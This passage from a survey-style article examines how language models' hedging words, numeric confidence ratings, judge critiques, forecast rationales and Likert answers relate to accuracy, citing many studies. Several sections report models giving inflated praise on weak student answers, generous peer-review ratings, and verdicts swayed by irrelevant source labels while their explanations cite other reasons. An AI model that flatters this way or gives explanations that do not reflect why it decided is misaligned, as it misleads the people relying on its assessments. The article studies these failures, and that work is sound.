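| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (summaries) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (summaries) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (summaries) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| All seven | 0.751 | 0.745 | 0.790 |

On their own, the hedges beat the numeric rating by only 0.006 in average AUROC, which is too small a lead to matter. The numeric rating did better in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and question set. Changing the cut-offs that decide which words count as hedges or checks shifted the ratio's average AUROC by as much as 0.126, about twenty times the lead.

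The ratio measures more than hedging because it also includes the checks, and longer traces have room for more hedges. Trace length alone had an AUROC of 0.70, so some of the wording's apparent predictive value may come from the model writing longer traces for questions that are hard for it.

The absence of hedges was more informative than their number. Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25%) contained no hedge from the model's list, and 96.1% of those led to a right answer, so a trace without hedges is strong evidence that the answer is right. About 80% of all answers were right, which implies about 75% for traces with at least one hedge, so the presence of a hedge is only weak evidence of a mistake.

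This rule's usefulness depends on how often the model writes without hedging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges in 53% of its summaries, and 98% of those answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash had only seven such summaries out of 775, and four of those answers were right. Seven cases are too few to estimate accuracy, but the rule is useless for that model because it so rarely applies. The researchers suggest switching the rule off for any model with fewer than four unhedged traces among its first 90.

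Companies' summaries could have made the rule unreliable by leaving out hedges from the full traces. Hedges were absent from 35% of the summaries, compared with 18% of the full traces. Yet answers with unhedged summaries were still right 98% of the time for Claude and 95% for Grok. Either the summaries kept most of the hedges that mattered, or these models seldom hedged before a correct answer.

The researchers also checked the 54 unhedged answers marked wrong and judged that only eight were clear mistakes. They attributed the rest to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. Counting just the eight as errors would raise the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. However, one person did the checking and reviewed just the answers marked wrong, so the check could only raise the figure. The original 96.1% is the better figure to compare with other results.

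Other studies have also linked hedging to mistakes, but without comparing it with numeric ratings. *SELFDOUBT* cites *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2025), which found that accuracy was up to 40% lower, in relative terms, when a trace contained hedging words. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied short explanations instead of traces. Four models labelled teachers' remarks in maths lessons, for example as "restating" a student's words, and briefly explained each label. Explanations for wrong labels were five times as likely as those for correct ones to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could".

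A classifier trained only on the words of these reasons predicted whether the label was right with 81% accuracy. The published scores imply that always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 54% of the time. The classifier picked up hesitant explanations, but much of what it learned came from other signals, such as explanations that contradicted their own labels. For "restating", the word "verbatim" pointed to a correct label and "rephrase" to a wrong one, because a teacher who rephrases a student's words isn't restating them.

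Word counts can also include hedges that don't express the model's own doubt. Ahtisham and colleagues illustrate hesitant reasoning with an explanation in which a teacher clarifies that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. The "might" is part of the idea the teacher is explaining and doesn't show how confident the model is in its label. The classifier could also do less well on new lessons. Several models labelled the same remarks, and the researchers divided the data at random, apart from balancing right and wrong labels, so the classifier may have met many of the test remarks during training, with another model's explanation attached.

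### What combining them adds

*SELFDOUBT* puts the two signals on a common scale and adds them. It subtracts the model's average for that signal from each value, divides by the standard deviation, and reverses the sign of the hedge ratio so that higher means more confident. Suppose a model's hedge ratio averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and its stated confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A trace with a ratio of 2 contributes −1 and a stated confidence of 95% contributes +1, so they cancel out.

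The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.751 and 0.745 for the separate signals, so most of the improvement over the stated number came from combining it with the hedges. Semantic entropy, which measures agreement among repeated samples, had an average of 0.741 and needed ten samples for each question. As a practical rule, the researchers accepted every answer whose trace had no hedges, and any other answer with an above-average combined score. This covered 71% of the answers, and about 90% of those were right.

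About nine-tenths of the improvement from adding the hedges to the stated number came from three models, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose stated numbers were the least informative. For the other four models, adding the hedges changed the AUROC by less than 0.015. For Qwen3 4B, the hedge ratio alone did slightly better than the two combined.

Picking whichever signal worked better for each model would have given an average of 0.779, about three-quarters of the way from the 0.745 for the numeric rating alone to the 0.790 for the two combined. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding a bad signal, and less from each signal catching mistakes that the other misses. Combining them is still useful for someone who doesn't know which to trust, because it doesn't require the marked answers needed to choose the better one.

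Trace length may offer the same protection as hedges. Adding length to the stated number gave an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.790 for adding hedges, and the difference could be due to chance. Hedges had a clearer advantage in the four models with full traces, but length did slightly better in the three with summaries.

A wider comparison also supports combining signals, though it didn't test this pair. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that use only a model's visible output, on four models and four question sets. No method was best in every case, but those that combined several signals did well under most conditions. All four of these hybrid methods combined repeated answers with some form of self-assessment, and none used hedges.

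Methods that compare possible answers also did well. DiNCo, for example, asks the model to state its confidence in each of several candidate answers. If a model gives 95% to 1955 and 80% to 1952 as the year Finland joined the United Nations, the two figures can't both be right, because they add up to 175%. DiNCo divides 95 by 175 to get 54%, then averages that with the rate of agreement among sampled answers. A written hedge such as "though it may have been 1952" would at least have hinted at the model's high confidence in that date, which the 95% alone does not show.

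### When the number writes the hedge

A system can produce well-calibrated numbers even if its language model is not good at stating them. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) studied questions on which a retrieved document might contradict what the model already knows. The model writes short notes of what it knows, such as who supervised a particular scientist. A small separate network, trained on notes marked true or false, then estimates the probability that each note is true.

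These probabilities were well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.01 and 0.05, and their AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84. The probability the language model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own note was correct had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.65. The good calibration came from the marked examples and from features such as how often the model repeated a note over six attempts, so it isn't evidence that a percentage written by the model itself would be equally reliable.

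Nor are the hedges in this system a second opinion, because the system derives them from the probabilities. If p is the probability that a note is true, the system calculates

c = pU/(pU + 1 − p),

where U is 2 for a note that helps answer the question and 0.25 for a true but peripheral one. It introduces the note with "I am confident" if c is at least 0.8, "I believe" if c is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "I am not sure, but possibly" if c is lower. A useful note with a 50% chance of being true has a c of 0.67 and gets "I believe". A peripheral note with the same chance has a c of 0.20 and gets "I am not sure, but possibly". The two hedges differ although the notes are equally likely to be true.

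The hedges still helped the model that read the notes and wrote the final answer. When Pham and Tran introduced every note with the same confident wording, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones fell by 7 points for one model and 9 for the other. A second trained component, which chose the final answer, was well calibrated on the kind of data it had learned from. On a different set of questions, its confidence averaged 49% for answers that were right only 18% of the time. Training on marked examples can correct the numbers, but the correction may not carry over to new material.

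### What changes between settings

Most of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from treating different kinds of hedge as one signal. Unprompted hedges in final answers are too rare to predict correctness well. Asking the model to hedge makes its wording more varied and less confident overall, which raises the wording's AUROC to about that of the numeric rating and lowers its ECE below the rating's. A reasoning trace has much more text in which doubt can appear, so it can predict correctness as well as the rating does without any instruction to hedge.

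The type of question also matters. With four options, the probability of an answer letter is the probability of choosing that answer, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. In a free-form answer, token probabilities also depend on phrasing, and models are wrong far more often on hard factual questions, so overconfident numbers are further off. Nearly all the evidence on hedges in reasoning traces comes from multiple-choice questions, and it may not apply to a long medical or legal answer, where one trace could contain doubts about many separate claims.

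The choice of measure can reverse the result. An organization that wants to estimate how many of its 1,000 answers are right needs calibration, and requested hedges were usually better calibrated. If it can check only 100 of those answers, it needs discrimination, and which signal discriminates better depends mainly on the model. The hedge-to-verify ratio has no calibration until someone converts it to a probability, because a ratio of 2 does not correspond to any percentage.

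### Conflicts within one response

These averages don't directly show whether the word or the number is the better guide when a single reply contains both "probably" and 95%. Terranova et al. and Tao et al. collected hedges and numbers with separate prompts, so the two never appeared in the same reply. A model that wrote "possibly" under one prompt and 90% under the other may have been reacting to the prompts, and might not give both in one reply.

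Separate prompts can also change the answers. In Wang and Zhang's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 89.0% of one set of trivia questions right when the prompt asked for confidence as a number and 85.6% when it asked for confidence in words. With 500 questions, some of that difference may be chance. But if the answers differ at all, comparing the two signals partly means comparing two sets of answers.

*SELFDOUBT* comes closest to direct evidence because it takes both signals, the hedges and the number, from the same response. Its AUROC values also provide a little information about conflicts between the two. When both signals rank a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, the same way, that pair adds equally to both AUROC values. Any difference between the values must therefore come from pairs the signals rank differently.

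Across all seven models, when the stated confidence and the reasoning trace favored different answers, each signal favored the correct one almost equally often, but the better signal varied by model. Suppose one answer has a hesitant trace and a stated confidence of 95%, another has a trace without hesitation and a stated confidence of 85%, and only one is correct. The 95% answer is more likely to be correct if both came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose stated confidence had the higher AUROC of the two signals, while the 85% answer is more likely to be correct if they came from Qwen3 4B.

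That doesn't establish how often an answer is right when its trace is hesitant but its rating is 95%. To find out, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of many hedged and unhedged answers with the same rating. Kumaran's finding that ratings track commitment more than correctness is a reason to expect a difference, since a model could waver between 1952 and 1955, settle on a date, and rate it highly because it has settled. An answer can also be wrong when its trace is unhedged and its rating is high. The eight clear mistakes among the unhedged traces had an average rating of 98%.

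## When a score does not follow from the written assessment

A judge model's score can conflict with its written critique even when uncertainty is not the cause. The judge may have had high confidence in both when it identified the double-counted interest in the loan answer but still scored the answer 9 out of 10. Researchers measure this kind of conflict with critique–score consistency, the share of judgments in which the written critique supports the score.

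### Ratings, verdicts and an auditor

The most detailed test is in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two judge models, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, marked answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as whether the answer mentions that iron tablets can upset the stomach. In one version, the judge labelled each criterion true or false of the answer. In another, it rated from 0 to 10 how fully the answer met each criterion. Two small models wrote the answers, which made eight settings, one for each combination of judge, subject and answering model.

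A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether each critique supported its verdict, given the answer and the criterion. Critiques supported true/false verdicts more often than they supported ratings in seven of the eight settings.

The auditor's test was easier for true/false verdicts to meet than for ratings. Under the auditor's instructions, a critique supports "false" if it identifies a single missing requirement, whereas a rating has to reasonably summarise how far the answer meets the criterion. If a criterion requires both a dose and a warning, and the critique notes that the answer gives only the dose, the verdict must be "false", but the rating could be 4, 5 or 6. True/false verdicts are also more likely to match the critique by chance. A random verdict matches a clear critique half the time, while a random score from 0 to 10 lands within one point of the score the critique suggests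 at most 3 times in 11, or 27%.

The order of the output may have helped the ratings. The standard true/false prompt asked for the explanation first, but the rating prompt listed the score first. In a separate comparison, putting the verdict first usually raised consistency. So if the judges followed the listed order, ratings did worse despite having an advantage.

Consistency is not accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues measured against the judgments of three stronger models. With the small judge, ratings were more accurate than true/false verdicts in three of four settings. With the larger judge, they were less accurate in all four. However, the two formats use different formulas. A rating's accuracy is

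1 − |score − reference score|/10,

so a judge that gives 7 where the reference is 4 still earns 0.7, while a wrong true/false verdict earns nothing. The same leniency affects the finding that ratings changed less when the researchers repeated the same request. A score of 6 followed by a score of 8 counts as 0.8 agreement, although a pass mark of 7 would have turned a fail into a pass. Comparing accuracy within one format is safer than comparing it between formats.

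GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the three reference models, so if it tends to interpret a criterion leniently, that affects both the consistency and the accuracy figures.

### Writing the critique after the verdict

Zhang and colleagues also compared true/false prompts that asked for the critique first, the verdict first, or no critique. Critiques supported the verdict more often when they came after it, again in seven of eight settings.

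The greater consistency when the verdict comes first may reflect rationalisation rather than better judgment. A judge that has already written "false" composes its critique with that verdict in its context. A fluent model can find reasons for either verdict, so even a judge that chose its verdict at random could be perfectly consistent. When the critique comes first, the judge chooses its verdict after writing its assessment, so a mismatch means that it departed from that assessment. The verdict-first prompt also asked for a "brief justification", and a short critique has less room to contradict the verdict.

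The verdict-first arrangement was the most accurate of the three in five of the eight settings, so the judge was not just inventing reasons for arbitrary verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, a mistaken critique may lead it to the wrong verdict.

The higher accuracy may not reflect sharper judgment either. Putting the verdict before the critique made the judges better at recognising criteria the answer met but worse at recognising those it didn't, so they had become more generous. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of met criteria and 70% of unmet ones when the critique comes first, and 90% and 60% when the verdict comes first. If the answers meet 70 of 100 criteria, accuracy rises from 77% to 81%. If they meet only 30, the same change lowers accuracy from 73% to 69%.

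A score can be useful for training even when it does not follow closely from its critique. When the researchers then used the judges' verdicts as rewards to train the answering models, a third property, how often rewards tied, also mattered. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight get the same reward. Ratings produced fewer ties than true/false verdicts in all eight settings and led to better-trained models in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though critiques supported them less often. Putting the verdict first gave the best result in 12 of 16 comparisons, although it did not consistently reduce ties, and many of the differences were small.

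When a model writes its critique before the score, a person reading a single judgment can treat the critique as a possible reason for the score. A critique written after the score can still point to real flaws, but its agreement with the score adds little evidence that the score is right.

### Mistakes that a judge names but hardly penalises

Even a judge that reasons first can deduct too many or too few marks for a flaw. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 student answers from high-school maths exams. Each judge had to analyse the student's steps against a rubric before giving a mark. The best, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave exactly the expert's mark on 37.9% of the answers and was off by two points or more on 26.3%. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, the two people agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two points.

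In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labeled this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 out of 14. The expert gave it 2. In another case, a student had to show that a sequence was geometric but checked only the first few terms, and then left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both problems but gave the answer 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

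An auditor would probably have passed both judgments. According to its explanation, Gemini gave credit for the later trigonometry under the convention of "error carried forward", by which correct work on a wrong intermediate result still earns marks. For the sequence, it awarded 6 out of 7 for the first part and 4 out of 7 for the second, a total of 10. Both marks follow from the critique under a lenient marking policy. The expert applied a stricter policy, under which a structural mistake loses the marks for everything that depends on it. Mao and colleagues conclude that the judge fails more in scoring errors than in detecting them.

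Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini's mark was off by two points or more. They attributed 26 of these errors, the largest group, to disagreement over how severely to penalise a mistake. Adding an explicit verification step raised Gemini's share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Even when the prompt included two marked answers to the same problem, Gemini and Qwen gave the expert's exact mark less than 40% of the time.

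For the trigonometry answer, the written assessment was a better guide than the score, since anyone who read "Major Error" would have known where to look. In another case, both were too generous. A third student stated the side lengths of a triangle without showing the algebra. Gemini noticed the omission but assumed that the student had done the work, called the solution completely correct and awarded 14 out of 14, where the expert gave 9. Mao and colleagues chose these cases because the gaps were large, so the cases can't show how often a good critique accompanies a bad mark.

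### Comments that are kinder than the mark

University grading shows the opposite problem, where the number is more informative than the words. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, analysed 3,041 answers to computer science questions, each marked out of 10 by a teacher and three models. The models' marks tracked the teacher's fairly well, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.82, but the models' comments were much less sensitive to quality. The next table compares comments on the weakest answers, which the teacher marked 0 to 2.

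| Comments on the weakest answers | Teacher | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Contain praise | 22.6% | 47% to 57% |
| Point out a misconception | 31.5% | 5% to 7% |
| Suggest an improvement | 3.3% | 60% to 77% |
| Average tone, from −1 to +1 | −0.07 | +0.17 to +0.26 |

A student who scored 2 out of 10 could easily read such a comment as mild encouragement. The models' tone did vary a little, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as uniformly positive. Its average over all answers was higher, at 0.37 to 0.40. The teacher's tone varied much more, reaching +0.45 for the best answers.

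This gap may overstate the mismatch between scores and comments. Zhao and colleagues grouped the answers by the teacher's grade rather than the model's own score, and one of the models, Qwen-flash, scored answers 1.28 points higher than the teacher on average. Some of its cheerful comments must have come with generous scores, so the two would have agreed. The tone measure also relies on word lists, so it may count the "improve" in "you could improve this" as positive. The comments' failure to mention misconceptions is harder to explain in these ways. If a comment lists omissions but not misunderstandings, the student cannot see why the mark is so low.

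The models also scored coverage, reasoning and terminology separately, which might have linked the comment more closely to the total. But these scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.99, so they were close to a single overall rating given three times. A model could write that an answer was accurate but poorly reasoned and still give almost the same score for both.

### Agreement without accuracy

A consistency check finds no problem when the text and the score are wrong in the same direction. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) generated reviews of 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and compared them with the human reviews of the same versions.

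| Reviewer | Average rating | Accepted minus rejected papers | Reviews with phrases such as "highly recommend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 1.53 | 44 of 192 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 16 of 50 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 0.09 | 21 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 | 47 of 50 |

Llama's enthusiastic text fits its high ratings, so an auditor would find little to object to. Yet its ratings were slightly higher for rejected papers than for accepted ones. The method made agreement between text and ratings more likely, because the models wrote each review one field at a time with access to the earlier fields. Fichtl and colleagues did this to make the reviews consistent, but it also means that a rating that agrees with the text is not an independent assessment of the paper.

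GPT-5 is closer to the maths judge. Its reviews covered 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that the researchers' method classed as essential, yet its ratings averaged 2.5 points above the human ones. Unlike Llama's, these ratings were still informative, with a correlation of 0.62 with the average human rating.

Ratings need to be checked separately from the quality of the written review. A GPT-5 judge gave Qwen's reviews an average of 5.8 out of 7 and the human reviews 3.5, but Qwen's own ratings barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones.

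### Whether the reasoning causes the number

A critique can support a score without having influenced it. One way to look for influence is to change something that should not matter and see whether the judge's explanation changes too. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five open models with seven to nine billion parameters to choose the better of two summaries, or declare a tie, and explain why. In most of the tests, the summaries were two paraphrases by the same language model. The researchers kept the texts the same and varied the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or to older software. The labels were absent, correct, swapped, or replaced by an uninformative but official-looking badge.

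When judges first saw swapped labels and then learned the correct ones, they changed 75% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries had stayed the same. The accuracy of the chosen summary therefore can't fully explain those verdicts, even when the judge gives it as the reason.

The evidence about the explanations themselves is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the change as

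(1 − cosine similarity)/2,

where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. When the verdict stayed the same, the average change was still between 0.75 and 0.81. This implies a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice, because even unrelated texts usually score around zero or higher. Tests of other cues in the same study gave changes below 0.3. The explanations probably did change, but by how much is unclear. Any edit to a prompt can also alter the wording of the output, and the experiment had no condition that changed the prompt in a trivial way without adding a label.

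A second measure scored each explanation 1 if it was closer in meaning to a description of the source that the labels favoured and 0 if it was closer to a description of the other source. The averages were about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and no more than 0.10 for the other three models. Explanations unrelated to the labels would average about 0.5 if they were equally likely to be closer to either description. These averages therefore don't establish that the explanations followed the labels.

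Tapwal and colleagues also tested a way to make the verdict depend on written evidence, called an evidence lock. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, with supporting quotations. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only these notes, which it can't edit, and the scores determine the verdict. With the lock, judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts when they were shown the correct labels. Much of the improvement may come from ties. Without labels, judges using the lock declared 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs equal, while judges with the simple prompt almost never did. A tie is the right verdict on two paraphrases, and it leaves no preference for a label to reverse.

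Naming the four criteria without locking the evidence did not keep irrelevant cues out of the judges' explanations. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 48% to 70% of explanations under the criteria prompt echoed the cue, for example by treating length as detail, compared with 30% to 55% under the simple prompt and 15% to 26% with the lock. The criteria prompt still had the judge give its verdict before its explanation, so it may have produced a longer justification rather than a more careful decision. All these results concern choices between two texts, not scores, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

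The opposite experiment changes the reasoning and measures how the rating changes. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each of 200 possible answers to common-sense questions. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and a possible answer was "bedroom". The argument for it was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against it was that many people share one. People and 17 models then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 to 5. The table shows the average change from ratings made without any argument, for the questions about social situations.

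| Argument shown | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | +0.10 | +0.57 | +0.62 |
| Against | −0.94 | −1.22 | −0.77 |
| Both | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

The arguments raised circumstances that might apply but added no facts about the situation, yet they moved the models' ratings by half a point to more than a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of correct answers fell most, and an argument against the right answer lowered the OpenAI models' ratings by 1.7 points on average. The length of an argument made almost no difference.

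Text that comes before a number can therefore change it, which fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that a poor critique can mislead a judge's verdict. But Palta and colleagues used arguments written by another model or, for GPT-4o, arguments that it saw in a prompt. A judge's own critique might have less effect if the judge had settled on a score before writing it, as the work on cached confidence ratings suggests can happen. Some of the arguments' wording could also have given away the conclusion. The one against "bedroom" begins by calling it "an implausible choice", so a model could have lowered its rating by copying that word without weighing the reason. For a closer test, researchers could edit a judge's own critique, for instance by deleting the sentence about the major error, and then ask for the score again. If the score stayed at 11, the deleted sentence had not affected it.

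### Forecasts and their rationales

A forecast's rationale sometimes determines the probability exactly. Suppose a model writes that one in four similar bills becomes law, and that committee support, which this bill has, is twice as common among bills that pass as among those that fail. The odds start at 1 to 3 and double to 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%. If the model then forecasts 65%, the number does not follow from the rationale. But many rationales only list considerations for and against without weighting them, and such a list is compatible with both 40% and 65%.

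*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models' probabilities fit their written rationales, using Prophet Arena, a benchmark of prediction-market questions. Each model gave a probability and a short rationale, and a judge model scored the match between them from 1 to 5. GPT-5 averaged 3.97, Llama 4 Scout 2.37, and three other models between 3.39 and 3.67. Human raters scored 170 of the predictions on the same criteria, and their average scores differed from the judge's by less than half a point. This agreement is close enough to trust the gap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout, but not the order of the three models between them.

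A rationale can score high on this match without having produced the probability. The models were also given the current market price, and most of their forecasts stayed close to it. On average, models given only market data forecast almost as accurately as those also given news articles. A model could therefore start from a market price of 62%, lower it to 60%, and write a sensible rationale about the news that would have suited 50% or 70% just as well.

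Asking a model about related events can reveal contradictions that don't show up in a single forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 50%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.1 with web search made many errors of this sort. When it forecast an event and its opposite separately, the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points.

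The simplest arithmetic repair moves both forecasts to 45%, the nearest consistent pair. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it wrong. We can't tell from the numbers alone which forecast to trust, but we might be able to tell from the rationales, because one may rest on recent polls and the other on a guess about the economy.

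Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the probabilities and rationales for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
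|---|---|
| Trained model with rationales | −9.3% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% |
| Trained model without rationales | −2.7% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% |

The trained model with rationales also reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. Without the rationales, it improved accuracy no more than the arithmetic repair did, so most of its advantage came from the rationales. The language model without this training removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate, so consistency alone does not guarantee accuracy.

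The rationales evidently contained useful information that the original probabilities did not fully reflect. This doesn't prove that each probability failed to follow from its own rationale, because the trained model read the evidence from several searches together and may have corrected one forecast with facts found for another. Giving the model only a question's own rationale would separate the two explanations. The forecasting prompt also listed the probability before the reasoning, so some rationales may have been written to justify a number already chosen. They were still useful, which is a good reason not to dismiss reasoning just because it was written after the number.

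### Averaging over the possible scores

One common repair gets more information from the score without changing the critique. It replaces the number the judge writes with the average of all the possible scores, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. Two essays that both received an 8 might then get 7.6 and 8.4, depending on whether the judge's next most likely score was 7 or 9. Merdjanovska and colleagues used a similar weighting for stated confidence.

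TrustJudge, a 2025 method, uses this kind of average to reduce cases in which a judge scores one answer higher but picks the other in a direct comparison. Yuan and colleagues' trained model works similarly, but it only answers "yes" or "no" to whether the event will happen. The forecast is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Averaging solves the problem of coarse scores, which matters for ranking and training, but it helps much less when the judge's marking policy is wrong. If Gemini had put a probability of 0.7 on a mark of 11 for the trigonometry answer, 0.2 on 10 and 0.1 on 12, the average would have been 10.9, still almost nine points above the expert's mark. Likewise, adding a decimal place to Llama's peer review ratings would not have made them informative.

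Averaging can produce a score that no critique supports. Suppose a judge is equally likely to treat the trigonometry mistake as fatal and give 2 marks, or to carry the error forward and give 11. The average is 6.5, which neither policy would produce. Reporting both scores would be more useful, because a person could then decide which policy applies.

If the critique comes first, averaging over the possible scores may make little difference. Gemini's critique of the sequence answer had already given the two parts 6 and 4 marks, so the total of 10 only required addition. Any uncertainty the model had was in those earlier marks, and the probabilities for the final number would not show it. Sampling several complete critiques, each with its own score, can recover some of this uncertainty but takes several times as much computation.

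The calculation also treats each score separately, so it can't fix conflicts between related forecasts. It might change the candidate's 40% and 50% to 41% and 49%, which would still make the wider victory more likely than the narrower one it includes.

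## When Likert ratings and free-text answers disagree

A Likert item asks how strongly someone agrees with a statement, usually on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Some researchers give these items to a language model playing a survey respondent, such as a shopper. Others use them to ask the model about itself, for instance whether it tends to add disclaimers. In either case, the model could also answer in its own words, and that answer may not match its rating.

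Likert ratings are harder to check than a judge model's essay marks, which an expert can check. Researchers can compare a simulated shopper's ratings with real shoppers' answers, and they can check a model's answer about whether it adds disclaimers against its replies to users. There is no agreed standard for checking a model's answer about how it feels.

### The pull towards the middle

A model that must reply with one digit often has little information to base it on. A 40-year-old shopper with a medium income could have almost any opinion of a new toothpaste. On a five-point scale, 3 is never more than two points from the right answer, so caution alone could lead a model to choose it. Models may also tend to agree with statements, because preference training may reward agreeable replies and many questionnaire statements describe good behaviour.

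*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) measured both tendencies in 37 models. Each model received the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and answered a 68-item questionnaire about work as each of them. To separate a tendency to agree from actual opinion, the researchers used scales that contain opposite statements. Someone who likes change might give 4 to "I welcome change" and 2 to "I resist change", for an average of 3. Someone who gives 4 to both, for an average of 4, is agreeing regardless of the content.

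The models' tendency to choose the middle of the scale was much stronger than their tendency to agree. They chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than the employees themselves did, and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often. Answers within one questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points for the models and 1.19 for people. The tendency to agree was only 0.24 human standard deviations higher in the models than in people, and it ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

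Models may favor the middle of the scale even more under ordinary prompts. In pilot runs, several models mostly answered near the middle, so the researchers added instructions to use the full scale and not to adjust answers to look good.

### Letters, forced choices and open answers

Early evaluations often recorded the option letter most likely to be the first token of the model's reply as its choice, without reading the written answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked this choice against the full reply in six models. On 414 opinion questions from US surveys, the two differed in 66% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13% for the much larger Llama 2 70B.

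First-token choices and written answers disagree partly because a reply may begin with "Sure" or turn into a refusal, so the most likely letter can be one the model would never have written. The first-token choice was also easy to sway. When the prompt showed a sample answer ending in "C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Written answers were more accurate on a knowledge test, and *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that they generally performed better. Letter probabilities are therefore limited as an internal proxy, because they are informative only when the model actually answers with a letter.

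Röttger and colleagues (2024) found a related problem with the Political Compass Test, which asks whether respondents agree or disagree with political statements. Models gave different answers when the prompt did not force them to choose an option, and their answers changed again when they could write freely. Some of these differences may not be contradictions, because a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" has no accurate option for an answer like "it depends on the tax".

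### From a written reaction to a rating

If a single digit loses information, a written answer might preserve it. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, using 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy a personal care product. The researchers, from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answer as the respondents, given details such as age and income.

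Their method, semantic similarity rating, begins with a short reaction from the model, such as "I might try it if it isn't too expensive". An embedding model encodes the meaning of this reaction and five anchor statements, one for each rating from 1 to 5. The method calculates the cosine similarity between the reaction and each anchor, and assigns more probability to ratings whose anchors are more similar. For the example above, it might assign 45% to a rating of 3, 30% to 4 and the rest to the other ratings. The researchers repeated this with six sets of anchors and averaged the results.

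They compared this method with two others. In one, the model gave a digit directly. In the other, a new instance of the same model read the written reaction and chose a digit, using examples of statements paired with their correct ratings.

The table shows two measures of fit. Distribution similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of human and simulated ratings. If 20% of people and 90% of simulated shoppers answer 3 or lower, the gap at 3 is 0.7, so the similarity is at most 0.3. The ranking score is the correlation between the products' average human and simulated ratings, divided by the correlation between the average ratings from two random halves of the human respondents.

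| Method | GPT-4o: distribution | GPT-4o: ranking | Gemini: distribution | Gemini: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct digit | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 | 80% |
| Written reaction, rated by the same model | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 90% |
| Written reaction, compared with anchors | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | about 90% |

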